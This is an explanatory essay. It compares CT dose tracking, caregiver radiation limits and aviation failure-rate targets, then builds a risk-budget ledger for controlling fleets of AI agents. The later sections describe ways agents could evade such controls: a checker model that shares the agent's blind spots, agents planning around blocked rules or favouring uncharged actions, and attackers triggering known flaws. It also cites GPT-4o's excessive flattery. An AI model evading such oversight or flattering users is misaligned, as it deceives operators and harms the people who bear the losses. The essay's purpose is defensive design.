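*European multicenter study on recurrent imaging practice in computed tomography* (Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 31 hospitals in 18 countries. Of the patients who had a scan in 2023, an average of 2.9% received at least 100 mSv between 2022 and 2024. Among everyone scanned at any time in those three years, the average was 1.3%.

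Brambilla and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the hospitals did not observe everyone in the larger group for the same length of time. But the higher figure is also biased, since people who have scans every year are more likely to appear in a group chosen from a single year. Neither figure includes scans at other hospitals.

At one large university hospital, no patient reached 100 mSv, while at another, 8.6% of the 2023 patients did. Patients at the two hospitals averaged 1.6 and 2.2 scans over the three years, a difference too small to explain the gap. The second hospital may have sicker patients, which would explain some of the gap, but it probably also gives higher doses per scan.

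### The cancers projected from CT

*Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu et al., 2025) projects that the 93 million CT scans performed in the United States in 2023 will cause about 103,000 future cancers, with a range of 80,000 to 127,000 under other assumptions. The researchers calculated organ doses for about 121,000 real scans, applied risk models based largely on atomic bomb survivors, and scaled the results up to the national total. If scanning continued at this rate, CT could eventually account for about 5% of new cancer diagnoses.

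The projection implies about one cancer for every 900 scans, but the risk varies widely with age. The projected risk was about 20 cancers per 1,000 scans for girls under one and 2 per 1,000 for girls aged 15 to 17. The patient's age is therefore relevant to the decision about the next scan, even if the dose history isn't.

AAPM (2025) objected that the study offers no direct evidence that a CT scan gave anyone cancer, and that it treats sick and healthy patients as having the same risk. Smith-Bindman and colleagues partly allowed for illness by leaving out scans in the last year of life. They acknowledged that the remaining patients may still have shorter lives than average, which would make the projection too high.

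In AuntMinnie's *ACR responds to CT cancer risk study*, the American College of Radiology (ACR), which represents radiologists, overstated the case by saying that no published study directly linked CT scans to cancer. *Balancing patients’ benefits and risks in computed tomography*, a viewpoint from the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which children who had CT scans later had higher rates of leukaemia and brain tumours. Some of those children may have had scans because they were already at higher risk, so the studies don't establish the size of the effect.

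AAPM also pointed to the danger of going without a useful scan. In a study of almost 12,000 people who had their appendix removed, the surgery was unnecessary for 10% of those who had only an ultrasound and 2.5% of those who had only a CT scan. The groups may have differed in other ways, but even a much smaller benefit would outweigh a cancer risk of around 1 in 900.

A national total of 103,000 cancers is therefore a good reason to look for unnecessary scans and unnecessarily high doses, but not to refuse a scan that a patient needs. Smith-Bindman and colleagues found that 28.5% of examinations scanned the patient in more than one phase. They say a single phase would often be enough for some high-dose types, such as abdominal scans.

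### Should hospitals track each patient's total?

The IAEA and several health bodies once backed a "Smart Card" project to track each patient's exposure history. The IAEA argued that doctors would choose scans more appropriately if they knew about earlier examinations and doses. It cited a survey in which referring doctors agreed, but their opinions don't show that their decisions would improve.

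In May 2021, the IAEA's *Joint Position Statement and Call for Action for Strengthening Radiation Protection* proposed that hospitals develop scanning protocols for patients who need repeated scans and monitor their individual exposure histories, according to the summary in the British Institute of Radiology's *BIR and UKHSA publish joint statement on radiation dose* (2023). It also proposed that doctors have the patient's earlier clinical and dose information, where possible, when they decide on a series of scans.

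AAPM, the ACR and the Health Physics Society responded that August with a joint statement (AAPM, 2021). It says doctors should base imaging decisions on clinical grounds, including earlier results, and not on the dose from earlier scans. The statement is due to expire on 31 December 2026.

Critics of tracking patients' cumulative doses feared that a high total would lead a doctor to refuse a necessary scan or choose a less accurate test. The American College of Radiology's *Disputed EHR Dose Levels Could Keep Patients From Getting Necessary Imaging Exams* (2021) added that the doses in electronic health records are not standardised. Mahesh (2021), in *Perspectives from the American College of Radiology*, argued that tracking patients' dose histories is costly and has no significant benefit, and preferred to spend the money on training and better protocols.

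The British Institute of Radiology and the UK Health Security Agency agreed with AAPM in 2023, except for repeated high-dose procedures on the same area over a short time, where tissue damage is likely.

AAPM has the better argument about the next scan, but the IAEA is right that a long series deserves planning. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness will probably need 20 scans of 10 mSv each. A special protocol that halves the dose would avoid 100 mSv over the series, which may justify effort that would not be worthwhile for a single scan. That calculation depends only on future scans, so it would be the same for a patient with no previous dose.

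Tracking a patient's total dose can also reveal bad practice. A total of 300 mSv may prompt someone to ask whether all the earlier scans were necessary, even though it doesn't make the next scan more dangerous. A hospital can review such cases afterwards without showing doctors a total that might lead them to refuse a scan.

### Reference levels apply to hospitals

Regulators and professional bodies control typical doses with diagnostic reference levels. They collect the median dose that each hospital gives for a procedure and usually set the level at the 75th percentile of these medians. A hospital whose median is above the level should find out why.

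Suppose the diagnostic reference level for an abdominal CT scan is equivalent to 10 mSv. (Real levels are set in quantities that the scanner displays, not in mSv.) A hospital whose median dose for this scan is 14 mSv should check its settings. But a large patient who needs 16 mSv for a clear image can have the scan, because the level applies to groups of similar patients and not to individuals.

A diagnostic reference level doesn't show whether a scan was necessary. A hospital could scan every patient twice for no good reason and still meet the level if each scan used a low dose.

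Brambilla and colleagues propose an additional level based on each patient's total CT dose for the year, which would also reflect repeated scans. Each hospital would find the total that a quarter of its patients exceed, then compare it with other hospitals' figures. A hospital whose figure was above the proposed level of 17.6 mSv would review its practice, but its patients could still have their scans.

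The level depends heavily on which hospitals supply the data. The same method gave 25.7 mSv in Slovakia and 34.0 mSv in a group of Italian hospitals. A hospital at 22 mSv would be below the Slovak level but above the new European one. The 31 hospitals in the new study were volunteers with strong quality programmes, which may have made their level unusually strict.

### Caregivers and visitors

A CT scan leaves no radiation in the patient, but someone treated with radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer can expose other people for days and may have to stay in hospital. A parent who sits with a child in hospital after this treatment accepts some risk for the child's benefit.

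A doctor can currently allow a visitor to receive up to 0.5 rem, five times the ordinary public limit, from a patient who can't yet go home, and hospitals need an exemption to allow more. In July 2026, the NRC proposed allowing caregivers up to 2 rem and other visitors up to 0.5 rem. By the NRC's risk figure, 2 rem adds about a 1 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer, and 0.5 rem adds about 1 in 4,000.

The NRC argues that a caregiver's presence may be part of the patient's treatment. Caregivers are usually family or close friends, receive no pay and knowingly consent to the exposure. The NRC also considers the higher limit acceptable because it is temporary.

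The last point is weaker than it looks because the proposed limits apply to each course of treatment, not each year. A caregiver who supported a patient through three courses in a year could receive 6 rem, more than a nuclear worker's annual limit of 5 rem.

The case for other visitors is also weaker. The NRC points out that their company comforts the patient, but doesn't say that they consent. For patients who have gone home after treatment, ICRPaedia suggests keeping an adult caregiver's dose to about 5 mSv (500 mrem) per episode, applied flexibly. Visitors who don't provide care, and young children, should stay within the public limit of 1 mSv a year.

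### Conditions for an exemption

Patients don't need a dose limit because they normally benefit from the exposure themselves and consent to it, and a doctor justifies each exposure. Consent alone isn't enough, so the ICRP recommends dose constraints for volunteers in medical research, who agree to be exposed even though most of the benefit goes to future patients. These constraints are ceilings that researchers set when they plan a study.

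| Person exposed | Who mainly benefits | Control on dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The patient | Justification and optimisation, with no cap |
| Caregiver | The patient, and the caregiver to some extent | 2 rem per course of treatment, as the NRC proposes |
| Research volunteer | Future patients | A constraint set for the study |
| Worker | The employer and its customers, though the worker earns a wage | 5 rem a year in the United States |
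| Member of the public | Mostly other people | 100 mrem a year in the United States |

These conditions can fail in medicine too. A doctor who worries about being sued for a missed diagnosis has a reason to order a scan the patient may not need, and the patient bears the radiation risk. When no dose limit exists, it is therefore important to review whether scans were necessary.

Someone who lets an AI agent spend their money, and approves each purchase after seeing the price, meets all three conditions, so a spending cap would add little protection. A clinic's agent that emails medical records doesn't qualify for an exemption, because the clinic saves time while the patients bear the risk of a leak. An exemption would also be unsafe if a supervisor approved hundreds of actions a day without reading them.

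The argument that past dose is irrelevant also may not always hold for AI agents. A doctor can estimate the next scan's risk without knowing about the patient's earlier scans. An operator is much less sure how risky an agent's next action is, and earlier losses may be evidence that the agent is faulty. Those losses can therefore be a good reason to refuse the next action, even if the harms from each action simply add up.

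## What does a risk-per-flight-hour target control?

Engineers who design aircraft systems limit the chance of a dangerous failure in an average hour of flight, regardless of how many hours the fleet has already flown, much as a doctor can judge a patient's next scan without counting the earlier ones. Regulators start adding up the risk only when someone finds a defect in aircraft already in service.

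### The worse the effect, the rarer the failure

Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation rules covers an airliner's systems, such as its hydraulics and electronics. Fatigue limits for the structure and the engine disks are separate. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the highest probability of failure the agency will normally accept for each level of severity.

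| Severity | Effect of the failure | How often it may occur | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | One or more times in each aircraft's life | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | A few times across all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million |
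| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never, in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 1 billion |

The probability is an average. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, then divide that number by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for catastrophic failures in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused 10% of these accidents. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share:

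1 in 1 million × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The regulators had first wanted manufacturers to show that the combined probability stayed below 1 in 10 million, but found this impractical. They instead divided the total among its sources, as officials do with a river's pollution limit. Unlike a river's limit, however, the FAA's guidance sets no figure for the sum. If a modern aircraft had 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, the combined rate would be three times what the British intended.

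The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the Concorde figures because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. It warns that the figures aren't goals for the accident rate.

### Arguing for a number nobody can test

To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without one. A fleet flying 15 million hours a year would take 200 years to complete the test.

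Engineers build a fault tree. They start with the catastrophe, list the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and estimate the probability of each failure from component data. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must happen together and add them when any one is enough.

Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if all three of its hydraulic systems fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a billion, which is the target. But if one in every 100 hydraulic failures has a cause that disables all three systems, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the target. On United flight 232, fragments of the burst disk disabled all three systems.

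For this reason, manufacturers must look for shared causes such as fires, leaks and maintenance errors. They must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and they generally can't meet this requirement by calculating that the failure is very unlikely. The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

The component data are imprecise too, so the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the target. But an acceptable calculated probability isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

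Design errors don't fit this method well. A worn valve may fail at a roughly predictable rate, whereas a software error produces the same wrong result whenever certain conditions arise, and nobody can test every state of a complex system. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which means checking the requirements, design and code more rigorously where an error could do more harm. This is a better precedent for AI agents than the fault tree, because agents' mistakes are more like design errors than mechanical wear.

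### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

A backup system can fail without anyone noticing until the main system fails as well. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised section 25.1309 and tightened the requirements for such hidden failures in new designs, effective 26 September 2024. The agency said weak standards for hidden failures had contributed to accidents and other incidents. The revision also made the safety criteria more consistent across an aircraft's systems and brought them closer to European rules.

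If a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer must now show three things:

- adding further protection against the failures would be impractical;
- once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one other failure have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

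The FAA's guidance gives an example that meets the one-in-a-billion target but breaks the last condition. A part fails unnoticed about four times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that it has failed is about 4 in 1,000. The second failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million per hour, so on a flight of two and a half hours the chance of both is 1 in a billion. The design still isn't acceptable, because the limit for hidden failures is 1 in 1,000. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce the chance of a hidden failure to about that limit.

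This part of the rule does limit an accumulated risk, since the chance of a hidden failure grows with every hour after the last check. The count can safely restart after a check because the mechanic has confirmed that the part works. A supervisor's review of an AI agent justifies restarting the count only if the review would reveal the fault in question.

The FAA first proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to nearly all significant hidden failures, including those that matter only in combination with several others. Manufacturers called this burdensome, and the agency narrowed the limit to pairs of failures.

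### Why a rate is not a budget

A limit on the rate puts no limit on the total number of accidents. Suppose a fleet flies 15 million hours a year and its catastrophic system failures have a combined probability of 1 in 10 million per hour, the most that the British regulators intended:

15 million × 1/10 million = 1.5 catastrophic failures a year

If the fleet flies twice as many hours, the expected number rises to three a year, although every aircraft still meets the target. To keep the total at 1.5, manufacturers would have to halve the rate per flight hour. Actual numbers should be much lower, because most failure conditions are rarer than the limit allows.

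The rate can also conflict with the definition it is meant to represent, under which a catastrophic failure is supposed never to occur in the combined life of all aircraft of a type. If a type flies 30 million hours in total, a failure with a probability of 1 in a billion per hour has a 3% chance of occurring at least once. If a popular type flies 300 million hours, the chance is 26%. The definition is close to a budget for the whole fleet, so an hourly rate that is low enough for one type may be too high for a type that flies more hours.

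There is still a good case for using a rate. Passengers, like patients, benefit from the flight that puts them at risk, and their risk depends on the rate, not on how many other people fly. A fixed limit on total risk would force regulators to ground safe aircraft whenever traffic grew. But the case is weaker for people under the flight path, who bear more risk as traffic grows and may get nothing in return.

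### Adding up risk after a defect

Once engineers know about a defect, they have to decide how long aircraft may fly before it is fixed. Before 2011 the FAA relied mostly on engineering judgement to decide this, according to its *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The agency then introduced the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates the number of deaths a defect will cause across the fleet. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) reported that the agency published a revised version for comment in March 2025.

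The draft FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula for defects that occur at a steady rate:

expected deaths = F × U × T × N × CP × FIR × EO

F is how often the defect occurs per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, T is the number of days and N is the number of aircraft (Σ in the handbook). CP is the chance that the defect leads to an accident, FIR is the share of people on board who would die, and EO is the number of people on board.

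Suppose a valve jams twice per million flight hours, and one jam in 100 leads to a crash that kills half of the 160 people on board. The fleet has 500 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day with 20 years of service left.

| Measure | Result | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if nobody fixes the valve | About 47 | 3 |
| Each passenger's risk of death per flight hour | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
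| Time until expected deaths reach 3 | 469 days | Fix the valve within this time |
| Time until expected deaths reach 1 | 156 days | Used instead after a fatal airline crash |

The valve's risk per flight hour is a tenth of the guideline's limit. A serious problem is visible only in the total risk over the roughly 29 million hours the fleet would fly before it retired.

The hourly measure is necessary for small fleets. If only two of these aircraft had a fault that gave each passenger a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per hour, it would take 117 days for expected deaths to reach three. But under the draft, aircraft shouldn't carry paying passengers at that level of risk for any length of time.

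These guidelines don't bind the FAA, which also considers how reliable the estimate is. The time limits are maximums, and airlines are expected to fix a defect sooner if reasonably practical, for example at the next routine maintenance.

European guidance starts from the individual aircraft. It limits the extra risk that an aircraft may take on from defects during its life, so a more dangerous defect has to be fixed sooner:

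permitted flying time = allowed extra risk ÷ extra risk per hour

Suppose the allowance for one defect is a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of losing the aircraft. If the defect adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour, the aircraft may fly 1,500 hours before the repair. If it adds 1 in a million, the limit is 150 hours. Unlike the FAA's fleet total, this limit doesn't loosen when few aircraft have the defect.

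An AI operator could use the same arithmetic after finding a fault. If a group of agents takes 50,000 actions a day, and the fault affects 1 action in 10,000 at an average cost of $2,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a day. An operator who will tolerate a loss of $250,000 has 25 days to fix it. Unlike a jamming valve, though, a flaw in an AI agent can occur more often once it is public, because attackers can trigger it on purpose. The operator should then allow much less time.

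### The estimate for the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Boeing had classified this failure as major because it assumed pilots would correct it quickly. As a result, neither the one-in-a-billion target nor the ban on single failures applied to the software.

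In December FAA staff used TARAM to estimate that, if nobody changed the software, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. That is nearly 1,000 times the 2025 draft's guideline of three deaths. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering the fault, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

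Converting the lifetime estimate to a few months makes the decision to let the MAX fly easier to understand. Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every two or three years. Fewer than 400 MAXs were flying, out of several thousand that Boeing expected to build, so the risk at that time was perhaps a tenth as high. On these rough figures, the chance of another crash within four months was 1% to 2%, and the expected number of deaths was two or three. That is close to the draft's ordinary guideline but above the stricter one for preventing a second crash.

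A second crash so soon could have been very bad luck, but more likely the estimate was too low. It depended on how often pilots would respond correctly, which is hard to predict. The FAA's certification guidance says it isn't currently feasible to put numbers on flight crew errors.

Congress ordered an independent review in 2020 because of questions about the estimate, according to the Inquirer's *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports after Boeing 737 MAX*. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method and no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in its results should affect decisions. It recommended more systematic modelling of how a defect leads to an accident.

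The 2025 draft addresses some of this by recommending that engineers repeat uncertain calculations with high and low values, particularly for human reliability. But it also tells them not to use deliberately cautious estimates, because exaggerated risks could draw staff away from more serious problems. That advice is sensible when the FAA is ranking many defects, but much less so after a fatal crash, when a high estimate may ground aircraft unnecessarily while a low one may allow another crash.

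## How would such a budget work for a fleet of AI agents?

A firm can set an action budget for its AI agents with the same division that European regulators use for a defective aircraft: the risk it will allow, divided by the risk of each action. Suppose a firm tolerates a 1% chance each year that its agents cause serious harm, such as a large leak of customer records. The agents take 200,000 external actions a year. If every action gets an equal share of the tolerated risk, that share is:

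1% ÷ 200,000 = 5 in 100 million

The firm's gatekeeper isn't that good. It can certify only that an approved action has at most a 1 in a million chance of causing serious harm, so the budget is:

1% ÷ 1 in 1 million = 10,000 actions

At about 548 actions a day, the agents would use up the budget in 18 days. If they worked all year, the chance of serious harm could be as high as 20%.

### Does the risk fade with time?

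The passage of time doesn't justify resetting the budget for lasting harm such as a leak. Restarting an agent may clear a malicious instruction from its memory, which makes its next action safer but doesn't undo its earlier ones.

Renewing the firm's 1% budget after every harmless batch of 10,000 actions, as the firm might propose instead, would bring the yearly chance of harm back to about 18%. A harmless batch is also weak evidence that the gatekeeper is reliable, because it shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 approved actions cause harm.

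The budget restarts every year only because the firm chose to state its risk tolerance per year. If it reset each January, the agents could take 10,000 actions in late December and 10,000 more in early January, running a 2% risk within days. A rolling 12-month window prevents this.

### Who holds the account?

"The agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent (a model configured with instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and nobody can guarantee that a copy is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

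The firm that grants the agents their authority should hold the budget account, because delegated authority can be traced to a person or organisation that an agent can't copy. A budget attached to the model would combine the actions of every company that uses it. A configuration changes whenever someone edits the instructions, and a process may end with its task, so a budget attached to either might not last. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) likewise warns against tying an agent's identity to a device or model instance, because these are temporary.

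Identifiers for individual agents still help trace a fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical copies. But Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which work like a common password. If agents share a key, a ledger can still add up the firm's actions but can't show which agent took them. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends giving each agent its own credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

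Otsuka and colleagues say that when an agent creates helpers, each step must narrow what the next agent may do. That rule is enough for permissions but not for budgets. If an agent with $300 left creates three helpers and lets each spend $300, no helper has more authority than its parent, yet together they can spend $900. The agent therefore has to divide its remaining budget among the helpers rather than copy it to each one, as it could with a permission.

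### When several companies are involved

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user can't tell which agent was at fault.

Under one proposal, the user, the agents and the outside services would each keep records, linked by a shared reference. An independent store would hold the records, because other parties have little reason to trust an agent's record of its own actions. The design is meant for investigations after the event and doesn't cover real-time enforcement. Like the American database of radiation doses, it could show that a limit had been exceeded but couldn't prevent it.

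Each company therefore needs its own budget, and one purchase may count against several. The user's budget should cover the price of the ticket, and the agency's should cover the loss it would bear if its agent made a booking mistake. These amounts measure different parties' exposure, so they should not be added together.

The company that makes the model is poorly placed to keep the ledger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one agent's session. The service that carries out the agent's actions, such as a bank, can track them better.

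Shared records also threaten privacy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and a secret job interview. Linked records could reveal both. But a service can check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, and a company can total its own agents' actions without a shared identifier for its customers.

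Standards for all this are at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, declined a request for a session on agent records in July 2026, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Flanagan reports that a session took place at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco.

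### Does a model update change the count?

When a firm updates its agents, the risks from their past actions still count against the budget, because the firm has already taken those risks. But the firm loses its evidence for how much risk to count for the next action.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and made it excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing only the part that changed could miss such a fault. A month later, a small change to the standing instructions of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. An "update" should therefore include changes to an agent's instructions, its tools and the code that connects them.

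Suppose the firm's agents have taken 6,000 actions, which used 0.6 percentage points of a 1% risk budget, when a new model arrives. Until tests support a lower figure, the firm assumes the new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm per action. The remaining 0.4 points then cover 400 actions instead of 4,000. If the firm can keep the old model running during the tests, it can avoid interrupting its work.

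### Can agents save or share a budget?

If the firm uses only half of its 1% this year and carries over the rest, it could run a 1.5% risk next year with the same two-year total. But a large carry-over would let many copies act at once, possibly with the same fault. A small carry-over is reasonable if the agents can't use it faster than their ordinary allowance.

Agents may also share a budget when the same people would bear the loss, as long as no single agent can use most of the budget. In the split-transfer test by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, limiting each agent to 5% of the shared budget cut the amount the attacker moved from $459,000 to $200,000. An agent can also block others by reserving budget it never uses, so reservations need an expiry time.

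Companies shouldn't sell each other unused budget, because different customers would bear the harm.

### Who could claim an exemption?

As with medical scans, an exemption depends on whether the person who approves the action also bears the risk, so human involvement alone is a poor test. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls it sampled, and says its method tends to overstate this share. The figure doesn't show whether that person would be harmed if the action went wrong.

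A firm could ask for an exemption by promising to compensate anyone it harms. But Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, so the firm should have to provide insurance or a deposit before getting one. Compensation would also do little for a patient whose records had leaked.

An agent may need to disconnect a hacked server after its budget has run out. Emergencies like this call for extra authority rather than an exemption from the budget, so the firm can count the action against an exception account and review it the same day.

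### Faster, copied and aware of the limit

Aircraft parts and truck drivers accumulate exposure slowly because the number of flights or hours in a day is limited, but an agent fleet can grow a thousandfold overnight. At 548,000 actions a day, the firm's yearly budget would last 26 minutes. A weekly report would come too late to prevent an overrun, so the ledger would have to approve each charge in advance.

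The accounting is fast enough for a fleet of agents, but human review is the bottleneck. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that a typical charge across three ledgers took 2.6 millionths of a second. Their test ran in one computer's memory and kept no permanent record, so a real system would be slower, especially across several sites.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely errors matched when AI agents answered forecasting questions. The correlation (ρ) was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

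N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2, so buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. The firm's agents may not show these exact correlations, because forecasting errors differ from harmful actions.

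The budget's sum is valid however the failures are related. But shared faults make the worst case larger, because one misunderstanding can cause hundreds of harmful actions before anyone notices, so the firm also needs an hourly cap.

Correlated errors can also invalidate the gatekeeper's certificate. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action 1 time in 1,000, and a second model that checks its proposals misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, 1 action in a million is harmful and gets through. If the second model is a copy of the first and misses every harmful action it proposes, the rate is 1 in 1,000, and the yearly budget covers only 10 actions.

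Osogami points out that several organisations may run the same agent without knowing about each other. The more organisations run it, the more likely it is that some copy will find a harmful shortcut, even if each organisation stays within its own budget.

Finally, an agent can plan around the limit. Truck drivers do this too, but an agent may be able to compare thousands of ways to reach its goal. When *RATION* blocks a call, it reports the broken rule to the agent. This helps a well-behaved agent correct its plan, but it also shows a misbehaving agent what to avoid.

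An agent that cannot see its balance might run out of budget halfway through a task, so it is better to show the balance but deny the agent access to anything that sets the charges. The firm should also inspect a random sample of uncharged actions, because an agent that avoids charges will favour them.

### Four ways to keep working

The firm wants its agents to take all 200,000 actions. It has four main options.

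| Option | Resulting yearly risk | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Charge only irreversible actions | About 0.7% | The gatekeeper is equally reliable for those actions |
| Improve verification | 1% | A failure rate 20 times lower |
| Have people review every action | 1% | Reviewers catch 95% of what the gatekeeper misses |
| Accept more risk | Up to 20% | The firm can bear the loss |

**Counting only irreversible actions** appears to use the least of the budget. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most tool calls only read or calculate, and in the benchmark runs that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined, 22% were external actions. Dividing 0.8% by 22% suggests that about 3.6% of external actions are irreversible, or 7,300 of the firm's 200,000. At a risk of 1 in a million each, they carry a total risk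 of 0.73%.

This estimate is rough because the figures come from different agents and tasks. The option fails if more than 5% of the firm's actions are irreversible, which is likely if its agents mainly write to customers.

Counting only irreversible actions against the budget can also fail to reduce the risk. Suppose 1 in a million is the gatekeeper's average chance of harm over all approved actions, and only irreversible ones can do serious harm. Each irreversible action then has about a 1 in 36,000 chance of harm, and 7,300 of them bring the total back to 20%. The firm must therefore test irreversible actions separately. It must also count a reversible action against the budget once it can no longer be reversed, for example when the return period for an order ends.

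Verifying a failure rate as low as 5 in 100 million would take about 60 million test actions without a failure. The firm's own agents would need 300 years to produce that record. Firms could pool their experience, but today's incident reports don't contain the necessary figures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and real harm occurred in 81 of those (24%). Many of the records describe researchers' demonstrations, so 24% is not the rate at which agent actions, or even agent failures, cause harm. The registry also doesn't count the actions that went well.

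Setting how much of the budget each action uses requires counts of both incidents and actions. If companies reported two serious losses in 4 million database deletions, for instance, the estimated rate would be one serious loss per 2 million deletions. Regulators should therefore collect counts of ordinary actions along with incident reports. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep activity logs for investigators, and the same logs could supply the counts.

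Meanwhile, the firm can narrow what its agents do. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that payments go only to approved suppliers, which is much easier to verify than an agent's judgement about whom to pay.

Human review of every action would take nine hours a day at one minute per action. The reviewers would be looking for something that happens about once in five years, so they would have little reason to stay alert. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works for a long programming task, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

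Reviewing only the 7,300 irreversible actions is more realistic. That is 20 a day, or less than two hours' work at five minutes each. The firm can test how well the reviewers catch harmful requests by planting some that the system won't carry out. If they catch all of 59 planted requests, the firm can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of similar ones.

A firm can reasonably accept more risk when it would bear the loss itself. If serious harm would cost the firm $2 million and each action has a 1 in a million chance of causing it, the average cost is $2 per action. The firm gains on average from any action worth more than that, provided it could survive the loss. This calculation doesn't justify imposing the risk on customers, who gain little from the extra actions.

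This firm's best plan is to test the gatekeeper on irreversible actions, have people review those actions, and keep the 1% tolerance wherever other people would bear the harm.

### Does a budget give false assurance?

If the risk assigned to each action is far too low, a ledger can show that the agents are within budget when they are not. Critics can fairly say that "1 in a million" sounds more certain than any current test of an AI agent allows.

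The cap on actions still helps when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the true chance of serious harm is 1 in 100,000 per action, ten times the certified figure. A fleet that stops after 10,000 actions has about a 10% chance of causing serious harm, instead of the promised 1%. Without the cap, it would take all 200,000 actions and the chance would be about 86%.

The danger is greater if the firm relaxes its other checks because it has a budget. Even the first action can be catastrophic, so a budget can't replace the gatekeeper. The firm should also stop the agents after any serious unexplained loss, however much of the budget remains.

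### Does it stop too much useful work?

Applied strictly, the firm's budget blocks 95% of the work. That is a strong objection to this particular budget, but removing the budget wouldn't make the agents any safer. The firm's tolerance, gatekeeper and workload are incompatible, so the firm has to change at least one of them.

Stopping agents when the budget runs out can also do harm. An agent might cancel an insurance policy and then be stopped before it buys the new one. To avoid this, the ledger should reserve enough budget for the whole task before the first step. An attacker could also use up the budget to halt the firm's agents, which is another reason to give each group of agents a separate share.

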